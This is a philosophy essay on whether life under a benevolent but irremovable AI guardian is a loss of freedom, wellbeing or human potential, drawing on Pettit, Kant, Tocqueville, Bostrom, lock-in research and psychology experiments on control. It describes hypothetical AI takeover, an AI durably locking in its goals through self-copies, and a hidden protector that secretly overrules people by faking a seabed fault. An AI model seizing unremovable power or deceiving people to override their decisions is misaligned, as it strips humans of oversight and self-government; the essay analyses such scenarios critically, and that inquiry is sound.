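Another argument concerns Marta's freedom rather than her wellbeing. On a common view, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* tests this view with slaves whose well-meaning master mostly leaves them alone. The view implies that they have a good deal of freedom, and more than the slaves of a cruel master. It also implies that a slave becomes freer if he learns to read his master's moods and so stays out of trouble.

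The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a different view, drawn from an older tradition called republicanism. He defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that people are free to the extent that nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". The kind master's slaves are better off than their neighbours but still unfree, because he could start whipping them whenever he liked. In 1769, Joseph Priestley made a similar point about the lightly taxed American colonies, arguing that a power able to make the colonists pay one penny could also make them pay their last.

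By this standard Marta is unfree, however pleasant her life is, because the AI could close the harbour tomorrow and she could do nothing about it. Bales's question of whether the AI's power is legitimate doesn't affect this conclusion, because Pettit's test is only whether anything controls that power.

Critics since William Paley in 1785 have objected that non-domination is only a complicated name for being secure against interference. If the chance of the AI mistreating Marta were one in a billion each year, she would be more secure than any citizen of any republic in history. Pettit's supporters reply that the aim is to make the master "less of a master", and that making him a better person doesn't do this. The reply clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it, because Paley's followers could ask why mastery matters if it never leads to anything bad.

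Much also depends on what makes power arbitrary. On one account, power isn't arbitrary if effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone knows about reliably control it. An AI that couldn't break its published side constraints might pass this test. Its rule would also literally be what the seventeenth-century writer James Harrington wanted, an "empire of laws and not of men".

On the other account, power is arbitrary unless the people under it control it. Pettit's example is Andrea, who gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her tonight, but he is following her instructions and must answer to her. Marta never gave the AI its power over her and can't take it back, so that power is arbitrary.

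The second account is more convincing when applied to an AI. If the AI alone interprets its constraints, they protect Marta only while it interprets them fairly. Even rules it always followed could regulate every detail of her day.

### Kept in childhood

Kant made an earlier version of the complaint in the 1790s. In *On the Relationship of Theory to Practice in Political Right*, he imagined a government as benevolent towards its people as a father towards his children. The subjects would have to rely on the ruler's judgement about how they ought to be happy, and on his kindness in wanting them to be happy at all. Kant called this "the greatest conceivable despotism". He held that rational beings have a right to set their own ends, so his objection applies even if the ruler chooses well for them.

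Kant's point about happiness applies most clearly to Tegmark's dictator, which enforces its own model of human happiness. It applies less to Marta, who mostly decides for herself how to be happy. But Kant also thought that citizens should protect their rights through laws expressing the general will, and the AI's laws don't express the will of anyone in the town.

Kant knew that people might like having guardians. In *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), he blames laziness and cowardice for so many adults gladly remaining immature, letting a book do their understanding for them, a pastor be their conscience, and a doctor choose their diet. He calls this immaturity self-incurred when people have enough understanding but lack the courage to use it. Kant never required people to understand more than their guardians, and the doctors of his day presumably knew more about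 diet than their patients did. A superintelligence's greater understanding would therefore not by itself show that people lack enough of their own.

Robert S. Taylor, a political scientist, argues that Kant supported enlightened absolutism throughout his career, but as part of a transition to democratic self-government that the monarch would start. A Kantian might therefore tolerate a guardian that was preparing people to replace it. Goertzel's AI Nanny wouldn't qualify, because it is supposed to hand control to a more intelligent AI.

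The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville came closer to describing Marta's town in *Democracy In America* (1840). He thought democratic nations had less to fear from tyrants than from guardians, and predicted a power that would be "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It would resemble a parent's authority if it prepared people for adulthood, but it would try to keep them in "perpetual childhood". It would meet their needs, manage their main concerns and gladly work for their happiness, as long as it alone decided what their happiness was.

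Tocqueville objects mainly that people who never manage anything gradually lose the ability to think and act for themselves. He therefore thought it especially dangerous to take away their control over small matters, because everyday obedience wears down the will, while obedience on a few great occasions affects people only rarely. He would have been inclined to think freedom less necessary in great things than in small ones if people could be secure in one without the other.

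By Tocqueville's reasoning, an AI that controlled weapons but left towns to run their schools and harbours would do much less damage than an AI that planned everyone's day, even if voters could dismiss it. He still thought an elected centralised government was far better than one that answered to nobody, which he called the worst form democratic despotism could take.

### A ruler who is reliably good

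Some of these arguments weaken if the ruler is reliably good. Priestley's worry about the last penny concerns what a power might do, and a trustworthy AI would never take that penny. People might still be unable to tell that the AI was trustworthy, because much of their evidence would come from the AI itself. But that is a reason to doubt a particular AI, and it would no longer apply if the doubt were resolved.

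Tocqueville's prediction could also fail, because a good AI might notice that people were losing their judgement and insist that towns manage their own affairs. Kant's and Pettit's objections would still apply, since they concern the relationship between ruler and ruled, whatever its results. But someone who cares only about results has no reason to accept them.

A reliably good AI ruler might also not want to keep ruling. If being good includes respecting people's self-government, the AI would let people remove it as soon as that was safe. If it never did, then either it was good only in the sense of looking after people well, or it had concluded that they would destroy themselves without it. Permanent custody under a fully good AI therefore depends on the claim that humans will always be too dangerous to themselves. How likely that is depends heavily on whether protective technology can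 catch up with weapons.

### Control that people only believe they have

Tegmark's hidden protector is an AI that gives people a strong sense of control while keeping the final say. Suppose Marta lives under one. After a long argument, she persuades her town council to build a new breakwater, and she is delighted. She doesn't know that the AI allowed it only because it judged the breakwater harmless. Otherwise, it would have stopped the project by arranging for the surveyor to find a fault in the seabed.

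A hedonist would see no loss here, since Marta's pleasure is the same either way. A desire theorist would disagree if Marta wanted real influence over the town, because believing she has it doesn't satisfy that desire. Similarly, *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes a theory on which a woman who is happy because she falsely believes that her husband adores her lacks wellbeing.

However, Marta's belief is partly true. If she had lost the argument, the town would have had no breakwater, so her persuasion did make the difference. She doesn't know that this was true only because the AI would have accepted either result. Her control is real only when the AI doesn't care about the outcome. If a hidden protector rarely intervened, most of people's control would be real in this sense, but all of it would depend on the AI's permission.

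People can benefit from believing they have control even when they don't. The belief may make them happier and keep them in practice at arguing and planning, which would answer part of Tocqueville's worry. But these benefits depend on their not finding out. If Marta learned the truth, she would probably value her victory less, even though the breakwater was still there.

Secrecy also makes the protector worse than an open ruler in one respect. Republicans want officials to give public reasons for their decisions so that people can challenge them, but nobody can challenge a decision that looks like a fault in the seabed. Tocqueville thought mild servitude could exist alongside the "outward forms of freedom" more easily than people believed, and a council with a hidden overseer is a good example.

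### One person's loss and everyone's

If all 8 billion people had an equal say in governing the world, Marta's share would be one part in 8 billion. Under the AI it is zero, a difference so small that it could hardly matter to her wellbeing. The same is true of everyone else, but humanity as a whole loses its entire say in how the world is governed.

The republican example of a neglected colony shows that these losses can occur separately. An empire denies the colony's people political rights but rarely interferes with them. After a successful revolt, the new government passes more laws than the empire did. People's daily lives may now be more restricted, yet most would say the nation has become freer. An AI that left everyone alone would put humanity in the position of the colony before the revolt.

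Welfarists hold that wellbeing is the only thing that ultimately matters. If they are right, and only individuals have wellbeing, then this collective loss of self-government is bad only if it affects particular people, and for contented people the effect may be small. Critics can reject welfarism, or they can argue that governing together is good for individuals in a way that their separate shares of power don't measure. A singer in a choir of a thousand adds almost nothing to the volume, but singing in the choir may still matter a great deal to her. The second reply works for people who take part in politics or want to, but it is weaker for people like Marta, and there may be many of them.

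### The defence of comfortable disempowerment

The philosopher Leonard Dung argued in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* (2024) that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. He reasoned that people will be able to build AI capable of this, that competition will lead them to build it, that some of it will have the wrong goals, and that disempowering humanity will help such AI achieve those goals.

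In an April 2024 forum discussion of the paper, Matthew Barnett objected that "disempowerment" could mean that humans receive less than 1% of world income but live well and are treated decently, or that they live in permanent poverty and oppression. He thought the first outcome was acceptable and more or less what to expect from AI. He argued that showing that disempowerment in this broad sense would happen doesn't show that it would be bad. Dung replied that he mostly meant oppression or extinction, but that both of Barnett's outcomes would be significant, despite important ethical differences between them.

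Barnett is right that people could live comfortably on a small share of world income. If AI made the world economy 1,000 times larger, 1% of it would be ten times today's world income. A small share also needn't make people powerless. Switzerland, for example, produces less than 1% of the world's output and governs itself. Barnett's good outcome would therefore be custodial only if people could no longer overrule or remove the AI systems that governed them.

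Humans may have difficulty keeping the 1%. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that humans would consume a lot and produce very little, and that societies have often treated such groups badly, as when communist governments dispossessed landlords. Barnett answered that both sides usually lose more from war than from trade and compromise, even when they have nothing in common. That gives less protection when one side is so much stronger that it would lose little by taking everything.

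The money might also be unevenly spread. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that some humans would still draw large incomes from capital after wages disappeared, but only a small fraction of people own much capital. The rest might depend on charity, which republicans count as a source of domination because the giver can withdraw it.

Barnett's supporters can also argue that humanity has little control to lose. He doubts that civilisation has ever had much central control over how its values change. Most people have almost no influence over world affairs, and billions live under governments they can't vote out. For someone in a violent dictatorship, a caring AI would be a great improvement. It might reduce some kinds of domination by protecting workers from their bosses and wives from their husbands.

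The best answer to the objection that most people already have little power is that being one of many people with a little is different from living under something that has all of it. Today's powerful people are human, and other people can outvote, outlive or overthrow them. Someone with no influence over climate policy can still join a party, and her granddaughter might lead it. Custody could still be better for many of the people who have the least power now, but on this view they should not have to accept a ruler they cannot remove in exchange for safety.

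Children are a common example of people who do well under an authority they didn't choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a relationship can be valuable overall even if parts of it are not. Children gained when the law gave them rights against their parents, and family life survived. So even if people benefit from an AI's care, they might benefit more if it had less power over them. Children also grow out of their parents' authority, which is the difference Tocqueville emphasised.

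Many religious believers accept the authority of a God far wiser than themselves without feeling degraded. A defender of AI rule can ask why, if absolute power is acceptable when its holder is perfectly good, a very good AI should be different. But believers usually think that God created them and cannot err, whereas an AI would be the work of engineers who could. Many also believe that God leaves people free to disobey. And people who lose their faith can stop going to church, but they would have to go on living under an AI they no longer trusted. Religious belief does show that people can regard submission to a higher power as dignified, so it would be wrong to assume that everyone who welcomed an AI guardian was being servile.

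Another defence of handing decisions to machines is that it brings practical gains. Krook cites an insurance study in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. He responds with the example of a car that won't take you to your best friend's birthday party because it is raining. In his view, no reward can make up for losing autonomy.

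Krook's main example is the "happy slave". Defenders of American slavery, such as George Fitzhugh, claimed that slaves were happy and that food and shelter made up for their lack of freedom. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook concludes that people deprived of freedom cannot be truly happy. He also cites Britney Spears, who told the judge "I just want my life back" about a conservatorship that let her father control her money, work and daily schedule for 13 years, although she was well enough to tour the world.

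Neither example proves Krook's conclusion, because the people in them were not safe and content. Slaves faced whipping and the sale of their children, and Spears objected as soon as she could do so in court. If Marta enjoys her life, it is hard to see what would make her happiness false. It is also hard to believe that no reward could compensate for lost autonomy, since people give up some of it whenever they join an army or enter a monastery.

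The examples are better evidence that powerful people misjudge whether those in their power are content. Fitzhugh had an interest in believing that slaves were happy, and slaves had good reason not to correct him. An AI guardian might have no such interest, but people who depended on it for everything might still hesitate to complain. If the AI also ran the surveys and decided what people learned about other ways of living, high contentment scores would be weak evidence that people had lost nothing they would want back.

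## What is lost if human development stops for good

Marta can be content even if humanity as a whole has lost something. Some philosophers judge a future partly by what people could have gone on to do. They might put a world of safe, happy people who never develop any further in the same category as extinction.

### Bostrom's classes of catastrophe

Bostrom gave the usual definition in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He counts two things as existential catastrophes: the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, and a permanent and drastic loss of its potential to develop well. He sorts them into four classes using the idea of technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has close to the most productive power and control over nature that it could feasibly achieve:

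- Human extinction, before humanity reaches maturity.
- Permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches maturity. For example, progress might level off a little above where it is today.
- Flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches maturity but in a dismal way that nobody can repair. One of Bostrom's examples is a world where machines replace people but have no conscious experience.
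- Subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

Tegmark's scenarios came later, but they fit these classes fairly well.

| Custodian | Likely class | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | Permanent stagnation | People might do nearly everything worthwhile without superintelligence |
| Hidden protector | Permanent stagnation | It might let people reach maturity slowly |
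| Benevolent dictator | Flawed realisation | It might share its technology and let each sector develop in its own way |
| Pet owner | Flawed realisation | An owner that liked clever company might let people grow |
| Zookeeper | Flawed realisation | The AI's own civilisation might be worth having |

Humans could also go extinct under a gatekeeper, since it does nothing to prevent extinction. The term "subsequent ruination" would apply to a mature civilisation that governed itself well and then gave power to a guardian it couldn't remove.

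### Would people have got there?

Someone who thinks that a safe, happy, unchanging humanity is a catastrophe has to defend four claims:

1. What humans could still achieve has enormous value.
2. Humans would have achieved it without the custodian.
3. The custodian prevents it.
4. Nobody can reverse this later.

Arguments that humanity's future has enormous value often rely on counting lives. Bostrom supposes that Earth could support a billion people for a billion years, or 10¹⁸ years of life. His lower bound for biological humans spread across the reachable universe is 10³⁴ years. By this count, a paradise confined to Earth would realise about one part in 10¹⁶ of what was possible, and would be almost as great a loss as extinction.

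The result depends on valuing the future by adding up the lives in it. Someone who wants everyone who exists to live well, but sees no value in adding more people, would see no loss in empty galaxies. She might still regret the music, proofs and ways of living that people never developed, but that loss is much harder to quantify.

The people who would have filled those galaxies will never exist, so none of them misses out. But people who do exist could lose something. If AI medicine let Marta live for thousands of years, she might have grown into a far more capable mind. Missing that growth would be a loss to her only if she would have wanted to become something so different. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats this lost growth as the main harm in an otherwise pleasant future. A small store of resources would also limit how long people could live after the stars burn out.

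A view that ignores people who never exist also implies that if everyone alive happily chose to have no children, the missing generations would be no loss, even though humanity would end. Some philosophers accept this, but many people find it harder to accept than the claim that potential matters.

Humans might have missed the best futures even if their development had continued. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that even an abundant future risks moral catastrophe, because a truly great future is a narrow target. According to a forum post, *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a companion essay describes it as very possible that humanity will miss that target.

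Suppose a safe plateau is worth 1, a great future is worth V, and people left free have a 10% chance of the great future and otherwise end up with nothing. Freedom is the better bet only if V is more than 10. If value depends on the number of lives, V is so large that even a tiny chance justifies the gamble. But someone who thinks a great future would be only three times as good as the safe plateau should prefer the plateau. The example undervalues freedom, because many free futures that fall short of greatness would still be worth something.

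### If AIs achieve it instead

A custodian might prevent humans from achieving great things but achieve them itself. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill points out that an AI that took over would probably go on to build a growing civilisation. He argues that the takeover would be bad in the long term only if that civilisation were worse than one under human control.

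How much is lost depends on what the AIs are like. Galaxies of machines that felt nothing and made paperclips would be a poor substitute for people. If the AIs were conscious, curious and kind to each other, it would be harder to say that the universe had lost most of its value. Bostrom's definition of existential risk even seems to allow for this, since an AI that humans built is arguably intelligent life that began on Earth. Sienicki and Sienicki note that anyone who allows successors to carry on humanity's prospects has to define what counts as continuity and reclassify the outcomes.

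Under one definition, from *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, minds that were never human can belong to humanity's future, but sufficiently alien AIs belong only if people within that future would endorse them after reflection. An AI custodian that held people against their will would probably fail this test, and its treatment of them would be some evidence about the rest of its values. A custodian that had shaped people to admire it might pass, which is a weakness of the test.

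Custody could be worse than extinction in one respect, because a custodian that controlled our part of the universe and let nobody develop could also prevent other civilisations from taking our place. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If no intelligent life returned to Earth, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50%. Together, these estimates give about a three in four chance that another civilisation would replace ours.

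### How long an AI could hold things still

Human regimes change because rulers die, heirs disagree with them, inventions upset the economy and neighbours invade. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, could remove most of these causes. They conclude that institutions built on such AI could pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

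The Forethought essay summarises how this could work. A government with no rivals writes a constitution and trains an AI to understand and enforce it. It builds police and military robots that obey the constitution and defer to that AI in disputes. It stores copies of the AI in several places so that no single attack or accident destroys them all. As the working AIs learn and change, the government reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares reloading the original to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. A custodial AI could preserve its own objective in the same way, without a government.

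Exact copying makes this arrangement far more durable than a dynasty, because a king can't correct his heirs against exact copies of himself. Suppose three copies of the AI each have a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting a given bit of data between checks. If the copies repair each other by majority vote, an error survives only when at least two of them fail on the same bit. The chance of that is about three in a trillion for any given bit.

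Finnveden and his colleagues call a feature of society locked in when people once could not have predicted its long-run state, but far fewer outcomes are likely now. This definition includes a ruler who could change course at any time but won't, which probably describes a custodial AI better than a ruler who can't.

An AI could secure permanent power in stages. MacAskill describes a regime that can hold on for 10 years, uses them to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure 40 more, which he calls reaching "lock-in escape velocity". For this to work, the risk of losing power must also fall fast enough from one term to the next. If the regime had a 10% chance of losing power in every term, its chance of surviving ten terms would be about 35% and would keep falling after that. But if the risk halved each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it would have about an 81% chance of never losing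 power.

Holden Karnofsky, whose series of posts argues that this could be the most important century in history, called lock-in one of the weakest points of his argument. *Weak point in "most important century"* explains that his discussion of it relied on some informal notes by Riedel, with no in-depth technical report. *AGI and Lock-in* has since filled much of that gap, but nobody can test a prediction about a million years. Reloading the original AI might not keep institutions true to their goals either. After 10,000 years it would face questions its makers never imagined, and different copies might answer them differently. The institutions might then keep their goals in name while drifting in practice.

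### Having no say now and never regaining it

Sienicki and Sienicki separate how much say people have at a given time from their chance of avoiding a permanent loss of it. They write the amount of say at time t as H_agency(t), their 0-to-1 measure. The chance of keeping or regaining a say is

Q_agency = P(no permanent loss of agency | F),

where F is the process that puts people's agency at risk, such as handing the government to an AI.

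H_agency and Q_agency can differ greatly. Danes had little say in their government under German occupation in 1943, but they had a good chance of regaining it. A democracy about to switch on an AI that nobody can remove has high H_agency, but its Q_agency may be close to zero. H_agency would be low during the 200-year term of Goertzel's AI Nanny, while Q_agency would depend on what happened at the handover.

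The tests for a custodial outcome concern only people's present power, so custody is an existential catastrophe only if the loss of power is also permanent and drastic. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that permanence needs separate evidence, and that failing to recover by a certain date does not prove it. Even a century of AI rule would not be enough without an explanation of why people had no realistic way to regain power, for example because the AI controlled all the chip factories and nobody remembered how to build another.

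Sienicki and Sienicki don't offer a calibrated scale for H_agency, and they leave open how to count influence that only a few people hold. The distinction still matters for judging a guardian. Someone who thinks Marta loses little from day to day might still object strongly to an arrangement her descendants could never end.

### Errors that nobody has noticed

Suppose a guardian AI had frozen the laws and morals of Europe and its colonies in 1700. It might have fed enslaved people better and cured their illnesses, but it would have kept them enslaved, because most people with power saw nothing wrong with slavery. The powerful would have been safe and content, and many would have considered their society civilised.

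Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, gives two arguments that our own society is probably committing some serious wrong without knowing it. The inductive argument is that most other societies have done so. Williams mentions the Romans, who were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. They didn't know how much moral progress they still had to make, and neither do we.

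The disjunctive argument is that our practices could be terribly wrong in many different ways. Even if each possibility is unlikely, it is much less likely that we have avoided them all. Suppose there are 20 such possibilities, each with an independent 5% chance of being true. The chance that at least one is true is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The way we farm animals is an obvious candidate, but others might not be on anyone's list.

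The argument in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe (Summary)* (Linch, 2019) rests on moral objectivism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, or on something close to it. A weaker version could do without that assumption, because people who don't believe in moral facts can still expect to reject some of their present values after learning and thinking more.

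Williams concludes that a society should treat finding its moral mistakes as urgent, and should save resources and stay flexible so that it can change quickly once it finds them. A permanent guardian could leave people unable to act on the mistakes they found, and might also slow the discovery. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations growing up without too much pressure to share their elders' values. People who lived forever, or who designed their children's preferences, could lose this source of change even without a dictator.

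A superintelligent guardian might notice our mistakes sooner than we would. It might quickly close factory farms, for example, which would be a real gain for the animals even if people hadn't concluded for themselves that the farms were wrong. But the AI would have got its values from people with the same blind spots, through their instructions or their writing. If it carried over one of their errors, people might be unable to correct it.

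### Development can also make morals worse

How much is lost depends on when development stops. A guardian that froze history in 1400 would have prevented the Atlantic slave trade, in which European traders forced around 12 million Africans onto ships. A freeze in 1925 would have left Germany with a much more humane government than it had in 1942. Using 1700 as the example makes a freeze look worse, because slavery eventually declined after that date.

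MacAskill acknowledges that refusing to lock in your values might seem morally reckless, since a fascist regime could take over later. But he adds that a fascist could say the same about liberal democracy. The argument gives everyone a reason to lock in what they already believe, so it can't show that any particular set of beliefs deserves to be locked in.

An open society can often undo a bad change, as people did when they abolished the slave trade, whereas a frozen society keeps whatever errors it has. This advantage shrinks once a regime can make itself permanent, because an open society could then fall under a bad one and be unable to remove it. A ban on permanent regimes would be more useful than a freeze, if someone could enforce it without becoming a permanent regime.

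### The case for stopping

Some people may think a good plateau is enough. Benedictine monks have followed much the same rule for nearly 1,500 years, and few people would call a monk's life wasted because his successor's will look similar. We don't usually think it tragic when a happy person never becomes as rich or accomplished as she could have been. If humanity had peace, health, friendship and interesting work, its failure to settle other galaxies might seem no worse than that. The comparison with monks is weaker if people have no way out, since a monk can leave the monastery and his order can change its rule.

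Others may accept that a higher plateau would be better but think safety matters more. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, which defends progress, acknowledges that a small chance of catastrophe can easily outweigh even large benefits from technology. Suppose that further development would make the future 20% better but carries a 20% risk of destroying everything. The expected value of continuing is then 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 times that of stopping, so people should stop. If development would make the future twice as good at the same risk, the figure is 1.6, and they should continue. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how good life on the plateau is compared with what might follow. Someone who counts potential lives will almost never want to stop, while someone who thinks the plateau already contains most of what matters may not accept even a small risk.

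These arguments support a long pause more easily than a permanent stop. Suppose people decide to stop for 1,000 years because development looks too dangerous. If they find a safe way forward in year 600, a rule that lets them restart gives them most of the benefit of both choices. But they might also restart by mistake. A permanent stop avoids that risk, but people could never restart, even if they discovered that they had been wrong to stop.

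## What psychology shows about losing control over one's life

Marta's contentment without power is an assumption of the example. Whether real people would be content is partly a factual question, and psychologists have collected evidence on it since the 1960s by giving people and animals control over small things and sometimes taking it away.

### Having control and believing you have it

A person has actual control over an outcome if what she does changes how likely it is. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, express this as a comparison between two probabilities:

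P(outcome | she acts) and P(outcome | she doesn't act).

If a light comes on 75% of the time when you press a button and 75% of the time when you don't, you have no control over it, even though pressing seems to work three times out of four. Similarly, if an AI always feeds everyone, their chance of eating is 100% whatever they do, so they have no control over whether they eat, although they never go hungry.

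People can overestimate or underestimate how much control they have. In *Judgment of Contingency in Depressed and Nondepressed Students* (1979), Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked students to judge how much control a button gave them over a light. Students who had more control generally thought they had more, but those who weren't depressed overestimated their control when the light came on often or won them money. Depressed students judged more accurately, although a 2022 replication by Amelia Dev and colleagues, *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, did not find this difference.

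### Shocks and free food

In 1967, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier ran an experiment on three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the first group received electric shocks that they could end by pressing a panel. Each dog in the second group was paired with a dog in the first and received shocks of the same length at the same times, but could do nothing to end them. The third group received no shocks. Later, every dog could escape new shocks by jumping over a low barrier. The first and third groups learned this easily, but six of the eight dogs in the second group failed. Since paired dogs had received identical shocks, the difference had to come from whether they could control them. Seligman and Maier concluded that the second group had learned that its actions made no difference, and the effect became known as learned helplessness.

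In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman reversed this explanation. They now think that passivity is the default reaction to prolonged bad experiences, and that animals learn that they have control. Much of the evidence comes from rats, some of which could end shocks to their tails by turning a wheel. Long series of inescapable shocks strongly activated the dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of cells in the brainstem that releases serotonin. Baratta and colleagues report that damage to this area prevented the later passivity, and that activating it with drugs produced passivity without any shocks. When a rat can end the shocks, its prefrontal cortex detects this and dampens activity in the nucleus.

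Control did not protect the rats from every effect of the shocks. Rats that could end the shocks lost as much interest in sugar water and running as rats that couldn't, and their stress hormones rose just as much. Most of the rats were male, so the results may not hold equally for females.

People show something similar in milder experiments. In *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli*, volunteers who had repeatedly heard sounds they couldn't prevent made less effort to avoid a new unpleasant one. They tried again once control was available. But during the uncontrollable phase they reacted much the same to unpleasant and neutral sounds, so some of the passivity may have been boredom.

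The revision matters for custodial outcomes because a competent guardian would prevent prolonged distress. Under the original theory, Seligman and Maier predicted that animals would also become passive if they got good things, such as food, regardless of effort. Under the new theory, passivity starts with suffering, so the shock experiments give little reason to expect comfortable people to become helpless. *Trauma-Informed Design of Supported Housing*, a review of housing design, states that people and animals expect by default to have no control over their situations. The shock experiments can't support such a broad claim, because they show how animals react to prolonged distress, not what they expect on an ordinary day.

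Few experiments have tested the effect of free food. Lowell Engberg and colleagues (1972) gave some pigeons food regardless of what they did and trained others to press a pedal for it. The birds that got free food were slower to learn a new task, which the researchers called "learned laziness". Other researchers soon disputed this interpretation, because learning to press a pedal may also have taught the other birds habits that helped with the new task.

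An experiment on infant monkeys is more relevant to life under a guardian. For *Control and Early Socioemotional Development* (1986), Susan Mineka, Megan Gunnar and Maribeth Champoux raised some groups of rhesus monkeys in cages where they could work levers and similar devices to get food, water and treats. Other groups received the same things at the same times but couldn't affect their delivery. The monkeys with control later got used to a frightening toy robot faster and explored a new playroom more readily.

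This suggests that control over good things matters too, even to animals that have never known anything else. But the monkeys that benefited controlled only some levers in a cage that the experimenters designed, stocked and locked. They had no influence over their keepers.

### Plants and visitors in homes for the old

The best-known experiment on people took place in a Connecticut nursing home. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suggested that residents were frail partly because they had almost no decisions to make. The home's administrator told residents of the fourth floor that they were responsible for their own lives. They could choose a plant to look after and decide which night to watch a film. On the second floor, the administrator stressed that the staff were responsible for making residents happy. Residents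 there also got a plant, but the nurses chose and watered it, and the staff picked their film night.

Three weeks later, Langer and Rodin judged that 93% of the people they assessed on the fourth floor had improved overall, compared with 21% on the second. According to the World Database of Happiness entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, staff ratings of happiness rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second, so the fourth floor was already rated happier at the start. The ratings covered only 45 people, about half of the 91 residents who took part.

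Eighteen months after the talks, 7 of the 47 residents on the fourth floor had died (15%), compared with 13 of the 44 on the second (30%). Rodin and Langer reported this in 1977 as a highly significant difference, with a z-score of 3.14, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in 600 studies. A year later they corrected the z-score to 1.73, which chance would produce about once in 12 studies, and called for "a more cautious interpretation".

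Few people noticed the correction. James Coyne, a clinical psychologist, found 848 scholarly citations of the study and six of the correction, as McKnight's reported in *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*. On the Science-Based Medicine blog, he called any effect on deaths in so small a study "likely spurious". A study this small could also easily miss a real difference, so the software engineer Mike Hall goes too far when he concludes in *Hotels and houseplants* that there was no true effect. If three more people on the second floor had survived, its death rate would have been 23% instead of 30%, so the result is weak evidence either way.

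Hall also points out that Langer and Rodin randomised floors rather than people. Langer and Rodin chose two floors with similar residents, but with only one floor in each condition, nobody can separate the effect of the talk from other ways the floors might have differed, such as better staff, more sunlight or fitter residents. Coyne suggested that residents might have benefited from changing their habits, for example by getting more exercise. The study also had no floor without a talk, so responsibility might have helped the fourth floor, or hearing that the staff would take care of everything might have discouraged the second.

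Later experiments were also small. One with bird feeders, described in the World Database of Happiness entry *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)*, had 40 residents in three groups. Another, *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, had two groups of 14 people.

In *Effects of Control and Predictability on the Physical and Psychological Well-Being of the Institutionalized Aged* (1976), Richard Schulz tried to separate the effects of control from those of predictability. He divided about 40 residents of a retirement home into four groups and had students visit three of the groups over two months. The first group decided when the students came and how long they stayed. The second received visits on a matching schedule and knew about them in advance, but couldn't change them. The third received surprise visits, and the fourth had none.

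The residents who controlled the visits and those who only knew when to expect them did better than the others on measures of health, mood and activity. But the residents with control did no better than those who only knew the schedule. This suggests that most of the benefit came from predictability, which a guardian could provide by publishing a timetable.

Schulz and Barbara Hanusa (1978) followed up 24, 30 and 42 months after the study. The two groups that had benefited, one that controlled the visits and one that only knew their schedule, had declined sharply in health and zest for life, while the other two had stayed fairly stable. Because the second group never had control, the result doesn't show that giving someone control and then taking it away is worse than never giving it, though people often cite it as evidence for that. The groups were also small, with about ten people each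 at the start and fewer by the end. At most, the follow-up suggests that losing something you could count on is harder than never having had it.

The shock experiments, by contrast, suggest that earlier control protects animals, since dogs that had first learned to escape shocks did not become helpless when they later received inescapable ones. Having had control might therefore protect the first people to live under a guardian, or it might make the loss more painful. Both findings could be true, because one concerns how well animals cope with new dangers and the other concerns how people decline after a good thing ends.

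### Workers, voters and the unemployed

Much larger studies follow people through ordinary life, but almost all of them show only correlations. The Whitehall II study recruited 10,308 British civil servants aged 35 to 55 in the 1980s. In *Low Job Control and Risk of Coronary Heart Disease in Whitehall II* (1997), Hans Bosma, Michael Marmot and colleagues measured job control using both the workers' own answers and ratings by personnel managers, so they did not rely only on how people felt about their jobs. Workers who reported low control in two surveys about three years apart had 1.93 times the odds of developing heart disease of those who twice reported high control (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 2.77).

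The result held after the researchers allowed for job grade and the usual risk factors, such as smoking. But nobody assigned the jobs at random, and people in low-control jobs may differ in ways the researchers didn't measure, such as childhood poverty. In *Job Strain as a Risk Factor for Coronary Heart Disease*, Mika Kivimäki and colleagues (2012) combined data on 197,473 people from 13 European studies. People whose jobs had both high demands and low control had a 23% higher risk of heart disease than other workers. If this link is causal, it accounts for about 3.4% of heart disease cases. Under a guardian, people might have low control without high demands, so this risk may not apply to them.

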